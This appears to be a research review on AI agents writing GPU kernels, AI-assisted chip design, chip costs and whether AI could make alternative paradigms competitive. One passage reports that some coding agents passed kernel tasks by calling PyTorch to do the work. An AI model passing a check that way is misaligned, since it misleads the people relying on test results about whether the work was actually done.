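The cuBLAS operations are standard mathematics that Nvidia has tuned for years, so they were easy to get right but hard to speed up. The vLLM operations were easier to speed up but harder to get right. Two agents were each tested with two models, and all four combinations failed on 13 of the 50 operations, including some kernels for attention and mixture-of-experts layers. Operations in an unfamiliar method would probably resemble the vLLM group, with existing code that is easier to beat on speed but more ways to misunderstand what the new code should do.

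To compare chips, Zang and colleagues used the 110 PyTorch operations on Nvidia's A100, chips from three Chinese makers, and two platforms whose makers asked to stay anonymous. The second system in the table, AutoKernel, is an agent built to write kernels, here running the Chinese model GLM-5.0. Each speed is relative to that platform's own version of the operation.

| Platform | Claude Code with Opus 4.6: correct | Speed | AutoKernel with GLM-5.0: correct | Speed |
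|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 92% | 0.86 | 87% | 1.00 |
| Moore Threads | 93% | 0.80 | 56% | 1.01 |
| Hygon | 88% | 0.87 | 64% | 0.99 |
| Iluvatar CoreX | 83% | 0.83 | 25% | 1.01 |
| Anonymous platform A | 89% | 0.18 | 53% | 0.82 |
| Anonymous platform B | 96% | 0.89 | 59% | 1.00 |

AutoKernel's fall from 87 to 25 percent shows that success on Nvidia's chips does not predict success elsewhere. But Claude Code kept most of its accuracy on every platform, so such a fall is not inevitable. On platform A, Claude Code's kernels were correct but less than a fifth as fast as the native ones. AutoKernel's kernels were much faster there on the operations it solved, which suggests that Claude Code's could have been faster too.

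Some failures came from the platforms' own software. At least 10 of the 110 operations ran into features that Iluvatar's software did not support, and its compiler sometimes hung or crashed. An agent can often work around such faults, but this takes time. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 used 1.3 to 2.1 times as many tokens on the other platforms as on Nvidia's A100 and took 1.7 to 2 times as long.

In tests by Zang and colleagues, specialised agents averaged about 5 million tokens for each operation they got right, while Claude Code with Opus 4.6 used 1.45 million. The whole study used over 15 billion tokens and cost about $20,000, or roughly $1.30 per million tokens. At that average price, 5 million tokens cost about $7. Zang and colleagues describe the agents as costly, but this is a trivial amount compared with an engineer's salary.

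The test covered only four models: Opus 4.6, GLM-5.0, Qwen3.5-27b and MiniMax M-2.5. It included no OpenAI or Google models and none of the stronger Claude models from later in 2026, such as Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Its accuracy figures are therefore better read as a minimum for current agents.

### Chips with their own language

Every platform in KernelGenBench accepts Triton, which models have often seen. Writing code for a chip with its own programming language is harder for them. *CANNBot-CAKE* (2026) reports that the language for Huawei's Ascend chips is rare in public data, and recommends giving models extra information about the chip and feedback from running their code.

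Chun (2026), in *A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop*, had AI agents gather that knowledge themselves. The agents wrote code for a chip from the Korean company FuriosaAI, using a recent and thinly documented programming language. They summarised the documentation, ran small experiments to measure the chip, and recorded which programs the compiler rejected. They then optimised three kernels for generating text with Google's Gemma-4-12B model. After 12 days, the kernels were on average 9.3 times as fast as the official versions. Each took at most 1.25 times as long as the chip needs just to read the model's weights, so further optimisation could gain little. The large speedup was possible because the official versions were evidently far from that limit.

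Three kernels are a small sample, but the result matters because lack of training data is the most obvious reason to doubt that AI could program a new chip. The agents needed access to the chip, though, and few were available. The agents screened designs with quick checks before testing them on the device.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?*, show how much such knowledge can add. They took 30 operations from Alibaba's live services, which run on Nvidia's H20 and another maker's accelerator, and weighted each by its share of computing time. The best of six ordinary coding agents reached 10.7 percent of the speed the hardware allows. Some agents passed tasks by calling PyTorch to do the work, which would fail on a chip that has no PyTorch kernels. A specialised agent with 298 reference files and 244 optimisation documents then wrote kernels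 that ran faster than the hand-tuned production ones on two attention operations. A brand-new chip would come with no such reference material, so agents would have to build it, as Chun's did.

### Turning a design into a fast kernel

*D2K-Bench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether AI can build something new. It separates designing a kernel from coding it. Agents wrote kernels for 26 operations on Nvidia's B200 twice, once from a plain description and once with an expert's design explained in words, but without the expert's code. An inventor who understands a method but cannot program GPUs could supply a similar explanation.

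One task comes from Muon, a method for adjusting a network's weights during training. In this task, Muon updates a 4,096 by 11,008 matrix in five steps, each with two multiplications that involve this large matrix. The expert design combines the updates in 4,096 by 4,096 matrices and applies them to the large matrix only twice. This reduces the multiplications that involve the large matrix from ten to four and changes the result only by rounding.

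The table gives each model's score as a percentage of the experts' score. The last two models' scores include a penalty for tasks without a correct kernel.

| Model | From the description alone | With the expert design |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 115% | 143% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56% | 86% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51% | 58% |
| Kimi K3 | 50% | 59% |

Opus 4.8 almost matched the experts when given the expert design, so it mostly lacked the idea rather than the ability to implement it. GPT-6 Astra beat the experts without help and still improved when given their designs, mainly because of the high-level mathematical ideas. Mamba-2's speed also depended on such an idea, the discovery that a recurrence can be computed as matrix multiplication.

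The PyTorch versions were plain descriptions of the operations in code, much like what a researcher might write for a new operation. The first correct kernels by Claude Fable 5, which the test used as its baseline, already ran about 18 times as fast. A researcher might therefore get most of the available speedup from an agent's first working kernel.

There are two reasons for some caution about GPT-6 Astra's lead over the experts. The expert kernels come from public projects such as vLLM and FlashAttention, so the models' training data may have included their designs or even their code. The agents also had access to the input sizes the test would time, whereas the experts probably wrote for a wider range of uses.

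Earlier models needed more human help. In a kernel-writing contest on the B200, a Baidu team compared kernels that agents wrote under human direction with those of a fully autonomous system. Across the five operations tested, the human-directed kernels were 1.35 to 13.25 times as fast, and two of the autonomous kernels were slower than those the organisers supplied (Shui, Ma and colleagues, 2026, *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation*). The humans chose reference code and suggested new directions when the agents got stuck. The two approaches also used different agent software, so human direction may not explain the whole gap. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) reports a similar division of labour, in which people wrote no kernel code but redirected the agents when they stalled.

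AI has also written a fast kernel for a recently invented operation. *CAKE* (2026), from Nvidia and Carnegie Mellon University, reports that agents wrote a kernel for Kimi Delta Attention that ran 2.05 times as fast as the official one. The operation's inventors had already worked out a form suited to matrix units and published a good kernel, so the agents did not have to start from the idea alone.

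### Operations outside neural networks

*Making LLMs Optimize Multi-Scenario CUDA Kernels Like Experts* (2026) argues that tests based on PyTorch favour the regular calculations of deep learning. Sparse networks, spiking networks and logic-based programs involve more scattered memory access and more steps that depend on the data. Tests from physics, databases and scientific computing cover some of these difficulties.

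*GPUPhysBench* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on 50 tasks in simulating fluids, solids and grains. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 50 correctly, but their code was usually much slower than code written by experts. Opus 5 reached at least 90 percent of expert speed on 22 percent of the tasks and took at least twice as long as the experts on 34 percent. No kernel from any agent was more than 5 percent faster than the expert version.

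The agents did best on regular grids, where each point needs data only from its neighbours. They did worst at detecting collisions, where the program must search for objects that touch, and at problems that require repeated approximation. On the approximation problems, code from the three best agents ran at about a quarter of the speed of expert code. Much of the speed on these problems depends on choosing a mathematical method that needs few repetitions, so better GPU programming alone would not be enough to match the experts.

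The contrast with D2K-Bench may partly reflect the time allowed and whether the optimised code was public. Sun and colleagues allowed only 30 minutes for a single operation and an hour for a full simulator, while Li and colleagues allowed 350 rounds of work per task. The optimised physics code was unpublished, so a model could not have memorised it. It also set a high standard, running nine times as fast as Nvidia's own solver library on one standard equation. Sun and colleagues did not test GPT-6 Astra.

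AI-written GPU code did better on database queries. *DataKernelBench* (Kumar, Perlitz and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ten models could speed up 22 standard queries on an H100. GPT-5.5 got all 22 right, and its code was 2.11 times as fast overall as the code from PyTorch's compiler. An existing database system for GPUs was 1.37 times as fast as the same baseline. The test stopped at the first correct version that was at least 5 percent faster, so GPT-5.5 might have achieved a larger speedup if it had continued. But the researchers had already translated each query into PyTorch, which is part of adapting it to a GPU.

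*HPC-Bench* (Cui, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports the weakest scores. It tested GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-Coder on 114 scientific and general programs, 22 of them for GPUs. Given three attempts at a GPU program, the models had about a 10 percent chance of producing a correct version at least 1.5 times as fast as the original. All three were well behind the best models of late 2026, and none could run its code and revise it. Feedback raised Opus 4.6's score from 41 to 87 percent in KernelGenBench, so the HPC-Bench result is weak evidence about current agents.

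### New operations

In the tests, the best agents almost always write correct kernels for familiar operations on Nvidia's chips, and they sometimes beat experts. There is less evidence for unfamiliar chips, but Claude Code's accuracy on six platforms and Chun's three kernels suggest that a shortage of public code is more of a delay than a barrier, provided that agents can run their programs on the chip.

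No test directly measures how well AI writes GPU code for a truly new operation. Kimi Delta Attention is recent but belongs to a well-studied family, and the physics and database tasks use established methods. None of these tests centres on capsule routing, spiking neurons or Tsetlin machines. A suitable test would give an agent only a slow, correct version of such an operation and compare the resulting kernel with the roofline limit, since there might be no expert kernel to compare it with.

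The agent could check its answers against the slow version, as in the existing tests. The physics results suggest that the first kernels for irregular operations would be correct but much slower than they could be.

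## Designing and manufacturing new chips with the help of AI

Even with perfect software, a method that cannot use matrix units has an efficiency penalty of about 31× on Nvidia's Rubin GPU, so removing that penalty requires a different chip. Hooker reported that a next-generation chip typically cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years to develop. Development still takes about as long, but developing a leading chip now costs several times as much.

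### From specification to working chip

*The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) describes 13 stages in taking a chip from an idea to volume production. After planning, architects choose the chip's main parts, such as its arithmetic units and memories, and the connections between them. Logic designers then write code that specifies how data move between those parts at every tick of the chip's clock. Verification engineers simulate this code to check that it behaves correctly, which can take up to 70 percent of the project's effort. In the layout stage, software translates the code into logic gates, places them on the chip and wires them together.

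The design team then sends the finished layout to a factory, a step called tape-out. The factory makes masks, the stencils used to print each layer of the circuit, and processes the silicon wafers for three to four months. Packaging joins the chips to one another and to their memory. Engineers test the first samples, correct errors, and install the chip in boards and servers before the factory increases production.

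Verification takes so much effort because a company cannot fix most chip faults with a software update. It has to pay for new masks and another manufacturing run. Wong and colleagues note that the first version of a chip rarely goes into production. Intel first switched on its Sapphire Rapids server chip in June 2020 and was still revising the design and masks two years later, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor* (2022).

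### The price of a new chip

*Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) puts the cost of bringing a leading design to market at well over $400 million, with hundreds of engineers working for 18 to 36 months. All three work for Verkor, which builds AI for chip design, so they benefit if the usual method looks expensive. Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design* gives a higher figure for a large chip on the 2-nanometre manufacturing process, one of the newest. That estimate assumes the company has no earlier designs to reuse, but most companies reuse or license standard parts such as memory controllers. Wong and colleagues say that only 20 to 30 percent of a typical chip's logic is custom.

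Older processes are much cheaper. ALLPCB, a circuit-board company's website, lists design costs of about $106 million for the 14- and 16-nanometre processes and $51 million for 28 nanometres. Early estimates for these processes were $310 million and $85 million, so the 2-nanometre figure may fall too. The first chip for a new paradigm could use an older process, though it would be somewhat slower.

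Whether the design cost matters depends on the size of the market. Suppose a company spends $1 billion a year on the dominant method, and an alternative needs a third of the calculations but has an efficiency penalty of 31 on a GPU. The alternative would cost $10.3 billion a year to run on GPUs. A new chip that reduced the penalty to 1 would cut this to $333 million, which is $667 million less than the dominant method, so the company would recover a $725 million design cost in about 13 months. A company that spends $10 million a year would need more than a century to recover the same cost, or seven and a half years if AI cut it to $50 million. An alternative therefore needs a large market to pay for its chip, but that market is hard to win without the chip. The neural-network chips of the 1990s had the same problem.

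Slow development also encourages chip makers to design for existing models. Tselepi, Sestito and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-centric generative AI models*, compare the histories of image generators and accelerators and find that new hardware followed changes in the models instead of guiding them. They argue that hardware cycles of two to three years are too slow to keep up with the models.

### AlphaChip and AlphaEvolve

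AlphaChip, which Google researchers led by Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie published in *Nature* in 2021, automates part of the layout stage. A neural network places a chip's large blocks, mostly memories, one at a time. It then receives a score based on estimated wire length and crowding, and over many attempts it learns to place the blocks better. The *Nature* paper reported that AlphaChip took under six hours to produce layouts that matched or beat those that took human experts months. Google has used AlphaChip for several generations of TPU. The company says it placed 25 blocks on the Trillium TPU with 6.2 percent less wiring than human experts had achieved.

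Critics dispute whether AlphaChip beats older software. In 2023, Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego rebuilt the method and found that a commercial tool and simulated annealing, a decades-old search technique, usually did better. Igor Markov, who worked at the chip-design software company Synopsys, argued in 2024 that the *Nature* paper left out data needed to check it. Goldie, Mirhoseini and their colleague Jeff Dean replied that Kahng's group had skipped the training on earlier chips and used far less computing power. *Nature* reviewed the paper again and let it stand with an addendum. Google's repeated use of the layouts is good evidence that they work. But outsiders cannot compare the methods on Google's own chips, so the size of the advantage remains uncertain.

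Goldie and Mirhoseini have since founded Ricursive Intelligence to automate much more of chip design. *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*, published by their investor Sequoia Capital, cites AlphaChip's curved and doughnut-shaped placements, which human designers would not have tried. Fudzilla reports that the founders think full automation could produce a new design in a few days. That estimate covers only the design, and manufacturing the chip takes months more.

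AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses Gemini models to propose changes to a program. Automatic tests score the variants, and the system builds on the best ones. It removed unnecessary bits from a TPU's arithmetic circuit for matrix multiplication. Google's engineers confirmed the change was correct, but standard software independently found the same saving at a later design stage, so this result added little.

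AlphaEvolve had more effect on Google's kernels. It found a better rule for dividing matrices into tiles, which made one kernel 23 percent faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. By Amdahl's law, this implies that the kernel took up only about 5 percent of training time. AlphaEvolve also sped up an attention kernel by 32 percent. All of these changes made the dominant paradigm more efficient.

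### Chips that AI helped design in 2026

OpenAI's Jalapeño, a chip for running trained models, provides the most practical evidence because it has been manufactured. Roach (2026), in *‘This is how AI should be used’*, reports that OpenAI halved the typical development time on this AI-assisted project, which would mean 9 to 18 months instead of the usual 18 to 36. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), Jalapeño has higher efficiency and throughput than Nvidia's Blackwell. *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, which OpenAI published in November, describes how the company's models improved Jalapeño's arithmetic circuits and also hardware from AMD. OpenAI has an interest in advertising its models' design skills, but it also took the risk of manufacturing the chip.

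AI agents did more of the work on four other designs, none of which had reached a factory when their makers described them. Verkor's agent built a simple processor called VerCore and an accelerator called VerTQ, which *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) presents. The startup Architect Labs announced an accelerator called Redwood. *From Seed to BLOOM* (Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues, 2026) presents BLOOM, a faster version of an open processor from the University of California, Berkeley.

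| Design | What people supplied | Time the AI took | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerCore | a 219-word specification and a reference simulator | 12 hours | finished layout |
| VerTQ | a page of instructions, research papers and existing software | 80 hours | FPGA layout and simulation |
| Redwood | a specification by two architects | under two weeks | running on an FPGA |
| BLOOM | an existing processor and a detailed procedure for the agents | under a month | full tests on FPGAs |

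VerCore is roughly as fast as an Intel Celeron from 2011, and its layout uses a research model of a 7-nanometre process. The agent also corrected its own errors. In one test, the processor wrote a wrong value because it executed an instruction that it should have discarded after a jump. The agent found the fault by comparing each result with the reference simulator, then traced it to the responsible circuit.

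VerTQ is more relevant to new algorithms. It implements TurboQuant, a key-value cache compression method that Google announced on 24 March 2026. Verkor published the design six weeks later and knew of no earlier hardware for the method. But the agent tested the whole system only on texts of 64 tokens, because it had too few simulation servers for longer ones. TurboQuant also supports ordinary attention, and designers already understand well what hardware that requires.

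Peddie reports in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon* that the AI system also wrote Redwood's drivers, firmware and kernels. A new chip would otherwise lack the software that GPUs already have. *Redwood* (2026) adds that the system generated formal proofs, which check a property of a circuit for every possible input instead of a sample. Architect Labs says Redwood outperforms Nvidia's Jetson, a chip for robots and similar devices, but Peddie calls the project "a prototype and a projection".

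BLOOM has been tested the most thoroughly. It completes 85 percent more instructions per clock cycle than the original processor and runs at a 27 percent higher clock speed, so programs finish 2.34 times as fast. It also takes up 33 percent more area, so its performance per unit of area is about 1.76 times the original's. The original took more than a decade of work, though earlier versions were only comparable to low-end mobile processors and left plenty of room for improvement. Cui and colleagues also spent many months developing the agents' procedure before the final run.

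The agents had to rely on feedback from an old 130-nanometre process because manufacturers keep the details of advanced processes confidential. A large chip company could give its own agents those details, while a university group or a startup might have to negotiate for permission to do the same.

*AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) reports a less conventional design called Frostbite. In tests before manufacture, it delivered 4.59 times the performance per watt of an in-order core, a simple processor that executes instructions strictly in sequence. The advantage fell to 3.83 times on 15 programs that AI had not tuned. An in-order core is a modest baseline, but the result suggests that agents can do more than adjust existing designs.

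### Factories, memory and packaging

Faster design shortens only part of the schedule. The table divides a 30-month project into stages and shows how the schedule changes if design work is done ten times as fast. The division into stages is invented but plausible.

| Stage | Usual time | With faster design |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture, logic design, verification and layout | 20 months | 2 months |
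| Manufacture and packaging | 4 months | 4 months |
| Testing and installation | 6 months | 6 months |
| Total | 30 months | 12 months |

The project becomes only two and a half times as fast, taking 12 months, and even with instant design it would still take ten. If an error forces the company to repeat manufacture and two months of testing, the 12 months become 18. A fast design team therefore gains more from avoiding errors than from working even faster. Avoiding an error also saves the price of new masks, which Krishna and colleagues estimate at over $30 million a set for a 2-nanometre process.

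Verification needs computing power as well as skill. Electronic Specifier's *Industry's first fully autonomous AI chip design engineer* (2026) reports that Nvidia's engineers use billions of compute hours a year to test designs. Agents can write and launch tests faster than people, but a startup with excellent agents and few servers could still have to wait for the simulations to run, as Verkor's agent did.

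Most chip companies have their chips made in another company's factory, since a factory for 2-nanometre chips costs about $28 billion, according to TechSpot's *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag*. Better designs do not add factory capacity or increase the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory chips that sit beside an accelerator. Patel and Singh cite a forecast that the shortage of this memory will last through at least the end of 2027.

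Large buyers have already reserved much of the supply. The market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and existing AI orders take up about half of available memory capacity, as Android Authority reported in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026). The International Energy Agency also lists chip packaging among the shortages that limit data centres, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). A paradigm that worked with ordinary memory and chips made on an older process would avoid some of this competition, but developers of one that needed large amounts of fast memory would have to bid against Nvidia and Google.

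### Reconfigurable chips

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) lets an inventor build a new circuit without a factory. It contains many small lookup tables with programmable connections between them. A table with six inputs stores an output for each of the 64 possible combinations, so it can perform any logical operation on them. Engineers change the circuit by loading new table contents and connection settings. Tselepi and colleagues recount that Microsoft put FPGAs in its data centres in 2015, mainly to rank search results.

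This flexibility makes FPGAs slower than custom chips. Verkor's agent designed an encryption circuit that reached 1 GHz on an FPGA and 3.2 GHz in a layout for a custom 7-nanometre chip. The agent restructured the circuit for each, because the version that was fastest on a custom chip mapped badly onto lookup tables. The manufacturing processes also differed, so the comparison is inexact. In 2007, Ian Kuon and Jonathan Rose compared circuits on the same process and found that the FPGA versions were 3.4 to 4.6 times slower, took up about 35 times the area, and used about 14 times the power. The FPGAs therefore did roughly 120 to 160 times less work per unit of silicon area. Modern FPGAs include ready-made multipliers and memories, which narrow the gap for programs that use them.

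A method that runs five times slower on an FPGA than on a GPU could therefore still perform better on a custom chip than on the GPU. Testing on an FPGA can also show that a method is poorly suited to GPUs before anyone pays for chip masks, as it did for the Tsetlin machine.

FPGAs also speed up the testing of custom chips. Cui and colleagues checked BLOOM on more than 30 trillion instructions. A software simulation running 10,000 instructions per second would take about 95 years to do that, while an FPGA running 10 million per second would take 35 days.

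### Physics-based chips

In *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs*, Aifer, Belateche and colleagues (2025) propose designing a new kind of algorithm together with a new kind of ASIC, a chip built for one type of work. They regard some form of hardware lottery as inevitable and want to choose the match between algorithm and chip deliberately.

Ordinary digital circuits use energy to behave predictably. Their outputs depend only on the current inputs, signals travel in one direction, the same inputs always give the same outputs, and a clock synchronizes the parts. Physics-based chips relax some of these requirements. Electrical noise, which a digital chip has to suppress, can supply the randomness that some algorithms need, including the diffusion models that generate images by gradually removing noise. A physics-based chip may need only a handful of components to perform a multiplication,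 while a digital circuit needs tens to hundreds of transistors.

Ising machines, for example, represent a problem as units called spins, each with two possible values. A connection between two spins sets whether they should be equal or opposite. If three spins should all be opposite to one another, at least two must match because each has only two possible values, so the best arrangement satisfies two of the three connections. The circuit tends to settle into such an arrangement without checking every possibility. Aifer and colleagues cite a machine that solved problems with 1,440 spins more than 1,000 times as fast as programs on ordinary processors. On larger problems, such prototypes often lose this advantage because loading the data and reading the results take too long.

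Amdahl's law limits the benefit too. If a physics-based chip can handle the work that takes up 90 percent of an algorithm's running time, the whole algorithm can run at most ten times as fast. Aifer and colleagues therefore recommend changing the algorithm so that the chip can do a larger share, much as Mamba-2's designers changed their model to suit matrix units. Training is also difficult because real circuits differ from their simulations, so settings that work in simulation often fail on the chip.

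Companies have since built early chips of this kind. Normal Computing, where several of the paper's contributors worked, announced in August 2025 that it had taped out CN101, a chip for linear algebra and random sampling. In October 2025, the startup Extropic presented a prototype, X0. Its researchers estimated that a larger chip based on their design could generate simple images with about 10,000 times less energy than a GPU. That estimate comes from an analysis of a planned system on a small image test, so it is weak evidence about language models. Both projects are in the first of the three phases that Aifer and colleagues lay out, in which a chip must show an advantage on one useful task. Later phases involve building chips large enough for practical problems and connecting them to ordinary computers.

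It is harder for AI to help design physics-based accelerators, because an agent has to simulate how voltages change over time. Aifer and colleagues point out that simulating a single NOT gate this way can take millions of calculations for one logical operation. Agents can still handle small circuits. *Multi-Agent AI Design of a Nanowatt Biomedical Low-Pass Filter* (2026) describes agents based on Claude Opus 5 that took a filter for medical signals from circuit to layout. But a physics-based accelerator would have far more interacting parts than that filter.

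### The installed base

In March 2026, TechInsights' *Chip Observer* (2026) estimated that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft would spend about $650 billion on AI infrastructure that year. By October, the four companies were planning as much as $740 billion in combined capital spending, based on figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Together with Oracle, they had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending by Bloomberg's count, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026).

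Not all of that money commits them to today's paradigm. The $3 trillion includes energy, leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items. A building with a power supply can also house other kinds of chip, and these companies could easily afford to develop a new kind, since $725 million is about 0.1 percent of $740 billion. The servers and networks are harder to reuse, and chip orders already placed are hard to cancel.

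Accelerators stay in use for years. In their 2025 accounts, Alphabet and Microsoft spread the cost of servers over six years, Meta over five and a half, and Amazon over five for some of its equipment. Amin Vahdat, who runs Google's AI infrastructure, said in 2025 that the company's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were still fully utilized.

Once a company has paid for a chip, it mainly pays for electricity and upkeep. An H100 running constantly at 700 watts uses about $490 of electricity a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, before cooling. To replace a working chip, a company has to justify the new chip's full purchase price against that small running cost. The case for replacement is stronger where power is scarce, because retiring an old chip frees electricity for a more efficient one. A company that needs extra capacity has to buy new chips anyway, so a newcomer has its best chance with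 those orders.

However, rival chips improve while a new one is being developed. Rubin multiplies 16-bit matrices about 1.8 times as fast as the B200, which came out roughly two years earlier. If that pace continues, a design that starts with a threefold advantage and takes three years to reach customers will arrive with only about a 1.3-fold advantage. If AI cuts development to 18 months, the advantage on arrival will be about 1.9-fold. Nvidia and Google can also use AI to speed up their own designs, which would reduce some of that gain.

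The installed base can also help a new paradigm, because companies that replace old accelerators may sell or rent them cheaply. Older GPUs compare better with newer ones on methods that cannot use matrix units. An H100 has only about a quarter of Rubin's speed in 16-bit matrix multiplication but about half its speed in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so a researcher with such a method could match one Rubin's 32-bit speed with about two used H100s.

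## Whether a capable AI could make a different paradigm competitive

AI agents can already write good software for some unfamiliar chips and shorten the design of new ones. A pessimist can accept this and still argue that large neural networks are safe from competition. The argument has six premises:

1. An alternative exists that is as capable as today's large neural networks.
2. AI can find it.
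3. It runs badly on the chips already installed.
4. Good software for it stays scarce.
5. New chips for it come too late or cost too much.
6. The dominant paradigm gains as much from the same AI help.

Therefore the alternative stays uncompetitive.

The first two premises are that a good alternative to neural networks exists and that AI can find it. If either is false, neural networks may keep their lead because they have no good rival, rather than because existing chips and software favor them. The other four premises are reasons why even a good rival would lose.

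The conclusion does not quite follow, because the premises leave out how many calculations the alternative needs. The argument works, by the break-even rule, only when the efficiency penalty exceeds the algorithmic advantage.

### Evidence that an alternative exists

AI researchers have replaced their dominant paradigm several times, so the current one may not be the last. *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research*, a 2025 paper by Jensen, Danks and colleagues for the Computing Community Consortium, makes this point and describes six candidates: neuro-symbolic, neuromorphic, embodied, multi-agent, human-centred and quantum AI. It presents them as possible but does not claim that any is likely. Some could still use large neural networks, for example as agents in a team.

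Neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit logic, is the most relevant candidate for people who want to check an AI's reasoning. Its symbolic part can show each step that led to a conclusion, but nobody has a general method for joining the two parts. Neuromorphic hardware could make checking harder, because its results can vary between runs and between machines.

Some people offer the human brain as proof that another route exists. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks the cortex runs a fairly simple learning algorithm that differs from a language model's and that researchers could discover. But the blogger Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that because the brain is a neural network, a more capable AI will very likely be one too. Neither view gives much reason to expect a system that people can check part by part,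 since nobody can read a brain's connections the way they can read a program.

A more general reason for optimism is the technological completion conjecture, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom states in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). It holds that if scientific and technological development does not effectively stop, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. This does not imply that people will build every possible technology, since different designs can provide the same capability. If airships and aeroplanes can both carry passengers across an ocean, the conjecture implies that people will cross oceans by air, but not that they will use both.

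If the capability is intelligent machines, neural networks alone could therefore satisfy Bostrom's conjecture. If powerful AI that humans can verify counts as a separate basic capability, and if it is possible, the conjecture implies that someone will eventually obtain it. The conjecture doesn't specify when or at what price, and Bostrom adds that people may obtain a capability without using it.

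Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach even with unlimited time, or it might depend on a technology that people could develop but never do. A permanent hardware lottery would be an example of the second. Bostrom doubts that such neglect would be permanent, because general progress can make a neglected technology so easy to develop that a tiny effort is enough. Cheap expert programming by AI would be progress of this kind.

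Alexander bases a rough timetable for the next breakthrough on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. If the last breakthrough was T years ago, the chance of waiting more than another t years is T / (T + t). The Transformer appeared nine years before Alexander wrote, so the chance of an equally important advance within three years is 1 − 9/12, or 25 percent. For an advance as large as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25 percent after about five years. These figures are weak evidence because the rule uses only one fact about AI, the date of the last breakthrough. Alexander's next paradigm could also be another kind of neural network.

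### The variety of AI research

An AI that learns from published research might inherit the field's preferences. If most papers concern one paradigm, the AI could become very good at improving it and rarely propose another. The first step is to establish whether the literature has become narrow.

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) tried to measure this in *A narrowing of AI research?* They collected 1.84 million scientific papers posted online up to August 2020 and identified those about AI. They then used an algorithm to group words that occurred together in the papers' abstracts into topics, and kept 557 of these topics.

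They used three kinds of measure. Balance is how evenly the papers are spread over the topics. The Weitzman measure adds up how different the topics are from one another, regardless of how many papers each has. The Rao-Stirling measure combines the two. For every pair of topics, it multiplies their shares of the papers by the distance between them, and it adds up the results. Two topics at a distance of 0.8 score 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2 if each has half the papers, but 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.072 if one has nine tenths.

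Balance and Rao-Stirling diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stagnated from 2017. The Weitzman measure rose earlier and levelled off more smoothly. The pattern was broadly the same with a different method of finding topics, a different definition of AI, and equal numbers of papers from each year. The plateau is notable because 60 percent of the AI papers appeared after 2018, and that many new papers could have covered more ground.

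Research involving companies was less varied than other research on every measure. Companies concentrated on language, vision, recommendation systems and computing infrastructure, and did less work on symbolic methods. MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley also had some of the least varied research for their size, although estimates for single institutions are very uncertain.

These figures do not directly measure the variety of AI paradigms, because topics can become more varied even as methods become less so. Diversity rose fastest just as deep learning was taking over, probably because researchers were applying the same method to many new subjects. The data also end before the boom in language models. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, a 2026 position paper, argues that shared tools and tests have since given these models momentum and narrowed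 the search for alternatives, but it offers no comparable measurement.

In a later essay for the OECD, Mateos-Garcia and Klinger concede that concentrating on one method might be efficient because it keeps researchers out of dead ends, but they think this view is too optimistic because no single researcher or company gets the full benefit of maintaining an alternative. Improvements to the dominant method are useful immediately, while the benefits of work on an alternative may come years later and go mostly to other people.

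### Ideas from AI research agents

*A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) predicts that AI agents will favour well-known methods, highly cited papers and established frameworks, because these dominate their training data. Several experiments have found such behaviour.

In the largest study, *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) used AI systems to generate 219,655 research ideas. They gave the systems five related papers at a time from 155 research areas and asked for new ideas. To compare these with human work, they converted the texts into lists of numbers that represent meaning and measured the distances between them.

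| | AI-generated ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Spread within a research area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Distance from the starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the next year's most common keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |

The AI ideas were 7.5 percent less spread out than the human papers, and they were more concentrated in 11 of the 12 fields, all except mathematics. They also stayed closer to their starting point than later human papers that cited the same work.

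Four of the five models were small open ones, but the fifth, GPT-5.4, had the least varied ideas, so a more capable model does not automatically explore more widely. Instructions made a large difference to how far ideas moved from the starting papers. A system told to be "unlike anything seen before" scored 0.382 for distance, close to the human 0.410, while a plain request for a new idea scored 0.265. But the system with the bolder instructions also had the least spread of the five systems tested, because its ideas moved in similar directions.

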